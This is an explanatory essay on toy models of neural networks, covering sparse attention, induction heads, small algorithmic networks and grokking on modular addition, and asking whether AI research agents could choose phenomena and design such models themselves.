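# Can AI research agents design illuminating toy models of neural networks?

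## What a toy model is and what designing one involves

A toy model of a neural network is a small network, a simple dataset or both, which researchers build to reproduce one behaviour of larger networks in a form that people can understand. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training feeds it examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its error. The largest networks have many billions of weights, and the people who train them often cannot explain why a network behaves as it does, even though they can read every weight. A toy model gives them a much smaller or simpler system to analyse instead.

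The term comes from physics. The Ising model, for example, explains why a magnet loses its magnetism when heated past a certain temperature. It includes only the interactions between neighbouring atoms, yet it still shows the sudden change, and for some materials it even gives the temperature at which the change happens. The "spherical cow" is a cruder model that treats a cow as a ball when estimating its heat loss, which depends much more on its size than its shape. Ziming Liu, who trained as a physicist and now takes a similar approach to neural networks, starts from these two examples in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026).

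*thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, sketches physicists' explanation of how a model as simplified as the Ising model can get anything right. Magnets and fluids behave much alike near their critical points because the microscopic details that distinguish them stop mattering at larger scales, so the model can leave those details out. A spherical cow, on the other hand, would be useless for studying how cows walk. A toy model is good or bad only relative to some phenomenon, meaning the particular behaviour its designer wants to reproduce and explain.

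### Simple networks and simple data

Physicists have to work with data from nature, but AI researchers can create the data as well as the network. Liu therefore defines a "model" as a network plus data, each of which can be simple or complex, giving four regimes.

Much of machine-learning theory pairs a simple network with simple data. Liu's example is *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), which studies why language models sometimes make no progress on a skill for a long stretch of training and then acquire it suddenly. Such jumps often coincide with a change in attention, the mechanism a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) uses to weigh the tokens, or pieces of text, in its input. Attention starts out spread evenly and becomes sparse, concentrating on a few relevant tokens.

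Their toy version has almost nothing in it. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d components each, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The network consists of one weight matrix and one attention score per position. Under mild assumptions its training comes down to two numbers: w, the degree to which the weight matrix has lined up with the correct one, and Δa, the lead of the last position's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they obey

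dw/dt = (1 + Δa) / (T√d)

dΔa/dt = w / (T√d)

The second equation implies that attention cannot change until the weights have changed. The first implies that the weights change slowly when T is large, because evenly spread attention passes on only a 1/T share of the relevant vector. After this slow start, changes in the weights and in attention speed each other up, and the loss falls sharply. The initial plateau should last for a time proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, and simulations of the toy network agree closely.

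A researcher can also keep a realistic network and simplify only the data. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, trained language-model architectures on synthetic tasks that each isolate one capability, to compare designs that ordinary training at academic scale could not distinguish. The work led to Canon layers, lightweight additions to a network that mix each token's internal representation with those of nearby tokens.

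The reverse pairing, complex data with a simple network, resembles traditional science, where someone proposes a simple law for messy observations. For example, a researcher who suspects that a dataset has a certain symmetry can train a network with that symmetry built in. If the network fits well, the data probably have the symmetry; otherwise they probably don't. She learns more about the data than about networks, so this counts as a toy model only in Liu's wide sense.

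Liu excludes only complex networks trained on complex data, the regime of mainstream AI, from toy models. One example of this excluded regime is a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise in steps) trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs.

There is no sharp boundary between toy models and more realistic ones. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues studied a "Domino effect", in which a network starts to learn some skills just as it finishes learning others. They proposed three models of it, each with a different balance of realism and simplicity. The same phenomenon can therefore have several toy models, and the designer has to decide how much realism to give up.

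### What makes a toy model illuminating

A toy model has to do more than reproduce a phenomenon. Imbue, an AI company, points out in *Autonomous theory discovery* (2026) that anything ever observed in a neural network already has, in a sense, a perfect explanation, which is the complete training program with its data and random seeds. Running the program reproduces the phenomenon, so within its scope this "theory" never makes a wrong prediction. But nobody learns anything from it, because it does not carry over to any other setting.

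A toy model is therefore useful because of what it leaves out. An illuminating one reproduces the phenomenon, is simple enough for people to understand completely, shows what the phenomenon depends on, and yields a prediction that researchers can check in larger networks. The training program meets only the first of these criteria.

The sparse-attention model does well on the first three. It has the plateau and the sudden drop, two equations describe its early dynamics, and it shows what sets the length of the plateau. Repetition shortens the plateau, which goes against the usual preference for varied data. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, the plateau shrinks by a factor of B. The network also leaves the plateau sooner if one particular vector turns up unusually often across the training examples. This holds even when Zucchet and colleagues test the network on data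 without that repetition, though the benefit is temporary.

The result on the last test is mixed. Zucchet and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer with ordinary, content-dependent attention on a more realistic version of the task. The sudden transition still occurred and each effect kept its direction, but the exponents changed. The length of the plateau scaled as T^0.99 and d^0.49 in the toy network, and as T^0.80 and d^1.29 in the Transformer. When one vector recurred across examples, power laws no longer described the plateau accurately, although repetition still shortened it. The Transformer was also much smaller than a commercial language model and was trained on synthetic data.

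In *Physics of AI*, Liu judges understanding by whether his predictions broadly match new experiments. He admits that his standard varies with his mood, from matching trends to matching numbers. His example of a numerical match concerns grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. He and his co-workers found that the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Such an exact claim is easier to refute than "more weight decay, less delay", and more valuable if experiments support it.

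Researchers have seldom tested a prediction from simple data at as large a scale as Allen-Zhu (2026) did in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2. On synthetic tasks, networks with fewer than 100 million parameters had done better with Canon layers. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of real text. In all four settings for Transformers, the worst run with the Canon recipe beat the best run without it on the average of 13 benchmarks, and the gain at the best learning rates was 0.8 to 1.5 points. At the usual academic scale of 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, noise had hidden the difference.

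Allen-Zhu is checking his own earlier predictions, but he has published the code and the results of every run. The agreement is also limited, because the small experiments did not predict how much Canon layers would reduce the amount of training data needed (about 30% at 8 billion parameters). The synthetic tasks had also distinguished the architectures on questions that require two steps of lookup, but on such questions even the 8-billion-parameter models scored too close to chance to be ranked reliably.

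A single successful prediction does not rule out that a behaviour appears in a toy model and in a real network for entirely different reasons. Liu himself says this criticism is common. In *What's the difference*, he adds that a phenomenon from a small network may become more pronounced in a large one, fade, or turn into a different phenomenon with the same cause. That is probably true, but it is dangerous because a designer who does not say beforehand what the phenomenon should turn into can excuse any failure by saying that it has been transformed.

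### Why researchers value toy models, and an objection

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the fullest recent argument for studying simple cases first. They point out that a network's architecture, data, objective and rule for updating the weights are all explicit, and that a researcher can record every quantity at every step of training. Learning is still hard to understand because too many parts interact nonlinearly. Physicists facing this kind of complexity solve a simplified case exactly and use the intuition they gain on harder ones, as they do with the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom.

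The deep linear network is a toy model made by removing every nonlinear step from an ordinary network. It applies a chain of matrices to the input, so a three-layer network computes f(x) = W₃W₂W₁x. It can only represent functions that a single matrix could, but because the matrices multiply one another, the output is nonlinear in the weights, and so is training. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved the training curves exactly for well-chosen starting weights and suitably normalised inputs. They showed that the network learns the components of the task one after another, strongest first. Ordinary nonlinear networks often behave similarly, learning simpler functions before more complicated ones.

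Simon and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this approach. Another standard simplification makes the network linear in its weights, but the simplified network cannot learn new internal representations, so it tends to overstate how much data a network needs. The nonlinear toy models that theorists have solved so far each describe one aspect of learning, and no framework connects them. Simon and colleagues also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. This is a problem for anyone who builds such networks, because if the laws of large networks can fail in a toy model, the toy model can also show behaviour that large networks do not have.

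The sharpest response came from a LessWrong reviewer, whose *Quick Paper Review* finds the applications weak for such a confident title. The reviewer says that theorists have mostly explained phenomena that experimenters already knew, and that the field has "yielded little practical fruit". The reviewer allows one exception, the rules for scaling hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which people choose before training). The best known of these, μP, lets engineers tune settings on a narrow network and reuse them on a wide one. Developers now use μP in production-scale training, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a summary of the paper by Imbue, a company with which Simon is affiliated. The reviewer argues that people could have found such rules by trial and error, or with a simple toy model.

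That last point supports toy models, and the reviewer goes further in the comments, saying that the toy models of superposition have "arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory" because at least one leading laboratory uses techniques derived from them in production. Superposition is a network's representation of more features (properties of the input) than a layer has dimensions. The reviewer's complaint is thus about elaborate mathematics that has produced little. A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly retracted it after learning that μP grew out of a cumulative line of theory whose predictions held up in practice. The reviewer remained doubtful about a theory that would explain why large networks generalise or which features they learn.

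Both sides, then, can agree that some toy models pay off. Neither gives a procedure for finding the ones that will.

### What an agent would have to choose

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps. The language model itself only produces text. The software around it saves and runs the model's code, then returns the output, including any error messages, as text for the model to read. The model then writes more code or revises its hypothesis, and the cycle repeats until time or money runs out or the agent writes up its findings. Liu describes his own work as much the same loop of running experiments, observing phenomena, forming hypotheses and designing the next experiments.

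Toy models suit such a loop because they are cheap and quick to train. Training one 8-billion-parameter model cost Allen-Zhu roughly $100,000, and he estimates that a run on the synthetic tasks costs a hundredth to a thousandth as much as real pretraining. Even smaller toy models can finish training in minutes, well within the half-hour limit that a tool such as Imbue Catalyst sets for each experiment by default.

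Often, though, the agent starts from work people have already done. They may give it a template, which is starting code that fixes the network, the data and the measurements. The agent can still test explanations and discard bad ones, but whoever wrote the template has already designed most of the toy model. In *AI4AI needs its own "world model"*, Liu describes a different division of labour that he is exploring, in which an agent picks toy models at random, runs them and flags interesting behaviour, while he interprets the results and suggests where to go next. That agent selects toy models but doesn't design them, because it isn't choosing them to study a particular phenomenon.

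Designing a toy model means choosing which phenomenon to isolate, what to remove from the real system, and what to vary. In their work on sparse attention, Zucchet and colleagues isolated one puzzling behavior of language models, the sudden end of a plateau. They removed the content of the tokens from the attention mechanism and always put the relevant vector in the same place, which reduced the mathematics to two equations. They varied sequence length, dimension and repetition. If they had varied only the learning rate, they would have seen the same jump but learned nothing about how the data control it.

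Liu claims that building toy models takes at most 10% talent and 90% hard work, given the right method. If that is right, agents that can run experiments continuously should be good at it once someone has written the method down. But if that small share of talent determines whether a toy model is worth building, running more experiments won't make up for a lack of it. Can a research agent make these choices itself, and well enough that people can learn something true about larger networks from the toy model?

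## Choosing which phenomenon to isolate

A designer can find a phenomenon to isolate in the odd behaviour of a large network, or by reducing a real architecture to its simplest version and observing what it does. She can also experiment with small networks before knowing what to look for. People chose the phenomenon in every case below, so these cases show what a research agent would have to do, but not whether one can do it.

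### Starting from an anomaly in a large network

A designer who starts from odd behaviour in a large network knows that the phenomenon occurs in the kind of network the toy model is meant to explain. But the toy model may not show the behaviour, or may show it for a different reason.

Liu has run into both problems in projects he supervised. In one, a complex network behaved strangely on real data, and a student built a simple dataset to reproduce the effect. The network behaved differently on the simple data, even when those data were made more complicated. The team eventually realised that they could simplify the real data instead, because it had an adjustable parameter. In the other project, a diffusion model did something intriguing on CIFAR-10. A student's toy version, a small network trained on two-dimensional points, did the same thing, but nobody could tell whether the mechanism was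 the same. The toy version's metric also did not carry over. Liu advised keeping the complex network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class.

In the method Liu calls interpolation, the designer connects the toy model to the real network in small steps, changing one thing at a time, and looks most closely at the step where the behaviour changes. Liu doesn't name the phenomenon in either of his stories, so the stories illustrate his method more than they support it.

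Good anomalies can also be scarce. In *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, asked the public to help find behaviours of GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters. Redwood already knew that the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a flower to" with "John", and it wanted to explain many more behaviours like this.

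### Starting from the simplest real architecture

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked in the other direction in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to reverse-engineer language models and found it most fruitful to start with the simplest ones and work up. A standard Transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons that process each token separately. The team removed the MLP layers and studied networks with at most two attention layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers of each kind.

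They gave several reasons for this cut. Attention heads, which choose earlier tokens and copy information from them, had no counterpart in the image networks that earlier work had reverse-engineered, and studying heads alone made the mathematics simpler. The researchers had also made little progress on MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters. They called this gap a major weakness in their work.

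They then added attention layers one by one. A network with none can predict the next token only from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, an attention head can also use an earlier token, so that "keep" followed later by "in" makes "mind" more likely. But a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the mistaken "keep … in bay".

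A network with two layers can form an induction head. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the induction head makes B more likely after the next A, whatever A and B are. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in the first layer has added to each token's internal representation a record of the token before it, so the representation of "sat" includes the information that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer attends to "sat" because of that record and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. A one-layer network can't do this, because the second head needs the first one's output.

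Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict such sequences, yet the heads still attended to the right earlier tokens. The team had also seen similar heads in large models, and experiments on such models had informed their whole framework, so they did not start from the small networks alone.

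### From a loose label to a testable phenomenon

Induction heads became a much better phenomenon to isolate once researchers defined them precisely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) admit in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the first definition was "a bit vague". It named a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. The weight analysis behind it was also much harder to do in large networks with MLP layers.

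Their new definition depends only on behaviour. Given a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and raises the model's predicted probability that this token comes next. Researchers can run this test on a Transformer of any size. Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. The two positions were somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

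The researchers used both measurements to follow 34 Transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply during the same narrow window early in training. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted this window, both changes shifted with it. In small attention-only networks, they could also remove heads and see how much in-context learning declined, which gave strong causal evidence that induction heads are responsible for most of it. For large networks, the evidence was mainly correlational.

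Later work makes the claim less certain. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies attention heads in GPT-J, a larger language model, that matter when a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. Several of them attend to the examples much as induction heads would, but don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also treats induction heads and these "function vector" heads as distinct but correlated mechanisms. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring "learning" in different ways, either as doing a task from examples or as a falling loss. The small networks did reveal a real component of large ones, but it is still unclear how much of in-context learning that component explains.

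### Nanda's case for toy language models

Neel Nanda, who analysed the small networks with Chris Olah, has based a wider argument on this discovery. He defines toy language models as Transformers trained in the same way as larger ones but with very few layers, and he has released twelve, each with one to four layers. Their inputs and outputs are readable text, and having so few layers in between leaves less room for complexity to build up.

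He raises the obvious objection that people ultimately want to understand large models. His main answer is that some circuits recur in networks of different sizes, with induction heads as his best example. He also thinks small networks teach researchers how to reverse-engineer large ones, but he is less sure of this because some techniques that work well in toy models seem to generalise less well. His "personal guess" is that the lessons carry over often enough to justify a good deal of exploration, provided people test how far they carry over.

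Nanda's practical advice is mostly about narrowing a phenomenon down. He advises the designer to find text that the small network predicts well, reduce it to a minimal prompt with a one-token answer, and look for similar prompts on which the network fails. These failures help the designer avoid inventing an elaborate explanation for a simple behaviour. Nanda also recommends pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. A network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" may only have learned to name a European capital. Comparing this prompt with one about the Colosseum, and "Paris" with "Rome" as answers, removes that ambiguity.

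This helps only once there is something to narrow down. One reader loaded a one-layer network, felt lost without a particular capability in mind, and asked Nanda how to proceed. Nanda suggested running the network on many texts and looking for tokens that it predicts much better than an even simpler network does. He also suggested looking for tasks that the network can't do but one with an extra layer can, a test that induction heads would have passed.

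A behaviour found in this way may still be specific to the small network. The "keep … in bay" error could be an example, because other parts of a larger network could mask it. Elhage and colleagues guess that these parts would mask it only partly, but did not check. The absence of a behaviour can also mislead a designer. Their two-layer network gained little from chains in which one head copies what another has already copied, but they suspect that such chains matter more in larger networks. In both cases, a designer can find out only by looking for the behaviour in larger networks.

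### Exploring without a goal

In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu (2025) thinks researchers abandon toy models too early. They build one to get a particular result, then move on to something realistic once they have it. He prefers to approach a toy model with "childlike curiosity" and examine it from every angle, with no fixed result in mind. He blames publishing culture for making this approach rare. A paper about a phenomenon has to either show it in many settings or surprise people, so he has discarded many fascinating observations that he couldn't turn into papers.

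Liu asks those who want to try to keep their experiments small enough for others to reproduce with little compute, ideally in a single notebook on an ordinary processor. The designer still begins with a question she cares about or a known phenomenon to reproduce. She then defines a simple toy model and commits to understanding it fully, which Liu considers the hardest part.

The recipe in *Physics of AI* asks which models, on which data, exhibit which phenomena, and only then why. It runs into a circular problem straight away. A researcher has to measure something to see a phenomenon, but has to know the phenomenon to choose what to measure. Liu offers four ways in:

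- Turn an abstract interest into an observable, meaning a quantity computed from the network. To study how networks learn features, he counted neurons that behave nonlinearly.
- Reproduce a known phenomenon and watch for others. People reproducing grokking noticed spikes in the loss, which then became a subject in their own right.
- Train on real data and log the usual observables.
- Take toy data, imagine how the network ought to solve the task, and measure whether it does.

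The choice of observable can matter more than a designer realises. Elhage and colleagues wrote software to measure how strongly second-layer heads use the output of first-layer heads, but a bug made it compute a different quantity, which responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out other interactions. This made the phenomenon look cleaner than it was. The corrected figure still showed the main connection but also several more, with two of the induction heads drawing on an additional first-layer head.

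When Liu sees something odd, he changes the random seed, the network and the data in turn. An effect that disappears with a new seed was probably an accident of one run. If it persists across seeds but appears with only one dataset, it makes sense to look for the cause in the data. An effect can pass all these checks in small networks and still be absent from large ones. Academics cannot afford to train the largest models, so in *What's the difference* Liu asks companies to publish the phenomena they see. He concedes that academics must first identify observables worth looking for.

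Free exploration can also lead back to something that people have already explained, but a result that looks familiar may need a different explanation. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes two small networks that both learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. One network, with ordinary trainable attention, combined its inputs as if adding angles on the clock face. The other, without trainable attention, also learned circular representations, but its outputs depended on the two inputs in a perfectly symmetrical way that the clock method rules out. A researcher who assumed that the first network's explanation applied to both would have been wrong about the second.

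### Reasons and instincts

Much of what these designers say about their choices could be used directly as written instructions. They prefer a behaviour that also occurs in large networks, that appears when they add one layer, that persists when the random seed changes, or that can be reduced to a choice between one right token and one wrong one. They remove MLP layers because they can't yet analyse them.

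Other parts of their accounts are harder to write down. Liu, in *When should I use physics of AI?*, tells students to find problems through curiosity and to consider impact only when they have too many ideas. His more concrete advice on timing, to enter a field when a few people care about it but before it grows quickly, helps in choosing a field but not in choosing between two odd curves. In *Physics of AI* he says that knowing which observables to log takes experience, and that how far to pursue an explanation depends largely on personality, beliefs and "scientific taste". Nanda advises a stuck researcher to absorb enough detail to stumble across something. The credits of the 2021 paper simply list Olah as having "discovered induction heads".

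To choose a phenomenon, a research agent would have to notice an anomaly, judge that it matters, and state it precisely enough to test. Noticing looks the most mechanical, since an agent could compare a one-layer and a two-layer network on far more text than a person would read, and repeat the comparison with new seeds. But a result is only anomalous relative to an expectation, so the agent would also need a reasonable idea of what the networks should do.

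Whether an anomaly matters is harder to check. The agent could look for the same behaviour in a larger network and search the literature for an existing explanation. Neither step would settle whether explaining the anomaly would teach people anything about other networks, so the designers rely on curiosity and taste to judge that.

The redefinition of induction heads is a good example of how to do the third task. The agent should specify the input, the quantity to measure and the result that would count against the phenomenon. People have often done this for agents by giving them a precise question.

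### Small networks that nobody fully understands

Even a precisely stated behaviour in a tiny network can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

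The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest. It has 16 neurons, with 16 weights from the input, 256 between neurons and 160 to the outputs, and it is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's practical target is to deduce that accuracy from the weights, at least as precisely as one could estimate it by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute.

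For a 10-parameter version that compares two numbers, ARC could do this by examining every region in which the network behaves linearly. It calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation, so the method soon becomes infeasible. In the 432-parameter network, ARC found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and that several others store the largest number with one input left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own network, and 11 of the 16 remained largely unexplained, so it had not found the algorithm that the trained network uses.

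In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented these networks as uninterpreted. ARC organises a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, that starts with untrained networks with random weights because methods for trained ones are "remarkably hard" to produce.

ARC sets a stricter standard than most designers of toy models need, because explaining a network's overall accuracy requires accounting for everything that affects it. Elhage and colleagues could explain induction heads while describing much of the same two-layer network only as a large collection of simple word associations. A designer who picks a narrow enough phenomenon can ignore most of the weights, but shrinking the network alone may still leave 432 of them to explain.

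## Deciding what to remove, what to hold fixed and what to vary

Once a designer has stated the phenomenon precisely, she can make her two remaining choices together by listing the properties of the real system and deciding whether to remove each one, hold it fixed or vary it. In *Physics of AI*, Liu counts the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the loss function and any regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay) as parts of the model, along with its architecture. The random starting weights also belong on the list. Researchers on grokking eventually discovered that the precision with which the computer rounds its numbers does too.

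### Three tests

The simplest way to test whether a toy model needs a property is to remove the property and see whether the phenomenon still occurs. If the phenomenon disappears, the property is at least necessary for it. For example, a Transformer cut down from two attention layers to one can't form induction heads, so they depend on having a second layer.

A designer can also vary one property while holding the others fixed. Removing a property shows only whether the effect still occurs without it, but testing a series of values can reveal a quantitative law, such as the inverse relation between weight decay and the grokking delay.

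She should also choose which quantities to track before looking at the results. Researchers can record hundreds of quantities during training, and some will probably happen to change around the time of a sudden jump. If she names a quantity in advance and predicts which way it will move, the results can prove her wrong.

In *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics*, Liu describes how he chose a quantity to track in grokking. He pictured the network as a student who first memorises the textbook and only later understands it. This suggested counting the memorised examples, but he didn't know how to do that. He couldn't use the number of parameters either, because it stays constant during training. He settled on the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, as a rough measure of how much of its capacity a network is using. The norm rose as the network overfitted, around steps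 50 to 100, and fell as it generalised, around steps 5,000 to 10,000.

### Grokking on modular addition

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported grokking in networks trained on small datasets generated by simple rules. It also found that networks needed more training to generalise when the dataset was smaller. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) then simplified the setting until it was possible to work out exactly what the network had learned. People made all of these choices. Grokking later became one of the templates for the AI Scientist, an early research agent, which therefore started with many of the decisions about what to remove, hold fixed and vary already made.

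The task is addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113. The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and must output the sum. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested on all the rest, so their test accuracy was exact rather than an estimate from a sample.

The network was a one-layer Transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Power and colleagues had used two layers. The researchers also left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard Transformers that makes the mathematics harder to follow. Each update used the whole training set, which removed the randomness of training on small batches. They set weight decay to 1 and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until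 around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

They also applied the removal test to parts of the trained network. Deleting the attention heads raised the test loss from 0.00000024 to 24.3, far worse than guessing. Deleting the connection that carries information around the neurons left accuracy unchanged, so they could ignore it in their analysis even though the network had been trained with it.

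### The algorithm inside the network

The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number n as an angle ωn, where ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency. More precisely, it stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs according to the school identities

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

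Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score of

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

You can check this by hand on a 12-hour clock. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 and 6 have angles of 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which corresponds to 60°, or 2 o'clock. The candidate 2 therefore scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

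With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the candidate answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives the wrong answer about 0.01 and the correct answer 2. The main network combined five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) this way.

Nanda and colleagues checked the wave patterns they saw in the weights by changing the network's outputs. When they removed everything except the components at the five frequencies, the test loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

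### Gradual change behind the sudden jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before behaviour changes suddenly. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies and a constant in its outputs. It shows how well the trigonometric algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when they delete only those five frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so the deletion should barely raise the loss of a network that relies on memory, but should greatly raise the loss of one that relies on the algorithm.

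The two measures divide training into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises, and excluded loss falls along with ordinary training loss. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss barely change, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. During this phase the network is building the general algorithm while still depending partly on memorised answers. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution. Test accuracy jumps only then, even though the algorithm was already in place, because the memorised components had been interfering with its answers.

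These observables break the rule about choosing in advance, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. To compensate, they repeated the analysis on the four other seeds. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 and then went through the same phases on different schedules, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The measures still can't predict when a network will grok, and they apply only to this task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, calls grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

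### Which settings proved decisive

Nanda and colleagues then varied the settings they had held fixed.

| Property | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions used for training | 10% to 90% | No grokking within 40,000 epochs at 10% or 20%; grokking at 30% to 50%; immediate generalisation from 60% |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.3, 1 and 3 | No grokking at 0; faster grokking with stronger decay |
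| Other regularisation | Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training; an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights | Grokking with dropout rates of 20% and 50%; none with the penalty |
| Modulus | 53, 109 and 401 | 53 required a weight decay of 5; 109 behaved like 113; 401 generalised immediately on 30% of the questions |
| Random seed | Five seeds | Grokking every time, but at different epochs |

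The decisive settings were limited data and regularisation. The researchers speculate that memorising takes more weight the more examples there are, while the general algorithm takes the same amount for any number. With enough examples, the general algorithm needs less weight than memorising, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. This would explain why a modulus of 53, which gives few questions to memorise, needed stronger decay.

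Later work developed this into a more precise account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising circuit. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that account correctly predicted two behaviours that nobody had been looking for. In ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability after further training on too little data. In semi-grokking, a network generalises late and only partially.

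The experiment with 401 shows how easily a designer can vary two things at once. Because the training share stayed at 30%, the number of examples rose from about 3,830 to about 48,000, and the researchers attribute the immediate generalisation to this increase. But when they cut the share to 10%, the network never generalised, even though it had about 16,000 examples, four times as many as in the main experiment. So the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. At 20% the network generalised immediately, so grokking may still occur somewhere between 10% and 20%, a range they did not test.

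### The role of the weight norm

Liu's choice of observable led to a simple explanation of the delay. After the network has memorised its training data, the training loss and its gradients are close to zero. Gradients normally change the weights, so weight decay is the only explicit force left. In the simplest version, it shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion at every step. The time the weights take to shrink from a large norm w₀ to the smaller norm w₁ at which the network generalises is then proportional to ln(w₀/w₁)/γ, where γ is the strength of the decay. Doubling the decay should therefore halve the delay. Liu's experiments confirmed this relation, which he had thought sounded too good to be true.

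Following the same reasoning, Liu started the network with weights at 0.8 times their usual size and kept the norm constant during training, and the delay disappeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also induced grokking on tasks involving images, language and molecules. This is good evidence that the cause they had identified isn't specific to arithmetic, but weaker evidence that grokking matters in ordinary training, because they had to induce it deliberately.

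*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports part of this account. In five configurations of the same width, grokking occurred once the weights had shrunk to a similar average size, regardless of architecture, optimiser or activation function (the nonlinear step in each neuron). With GELU, a smoother function than ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), the network reached the same threshold 6.9 times faster. But weight decay helped only within a narrow range of strengths, so Liu's inverse law cannot hold at every strength.

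*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) more seriously challenged the view that grokking requires weight decay. It reports grokking without regularisation on three commonly used datasets. Its experiments replaced softmax, the step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, with a version less vulnerable to rounding errors. The networks then generalised without the usual rapid fall in weight norm. Weight decay had seemed necessary because the earlier experiments all used the ordinary softmax at ordinary precision, which most designers had not thought of as a choice. A result that depends on a property shared by every experiment can be mistaken for a general law.

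### When properties interact

Varying one property at a time works well when the effects are separate. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) shows how it can fail when they interact, using the same 113-number task. The experiments tested two changes to a one-layer network, separately and together: adding weight decay, and building the starting weights from the waves that the trigonometric algorithm uses. None of the ten networks with neither change generalised within 50,000 epochs. With weight decay alone, two did. With the special starting weights alone, none did, and their best test accuracy was no better than guessing. With both changes, eight of the ten generalised.

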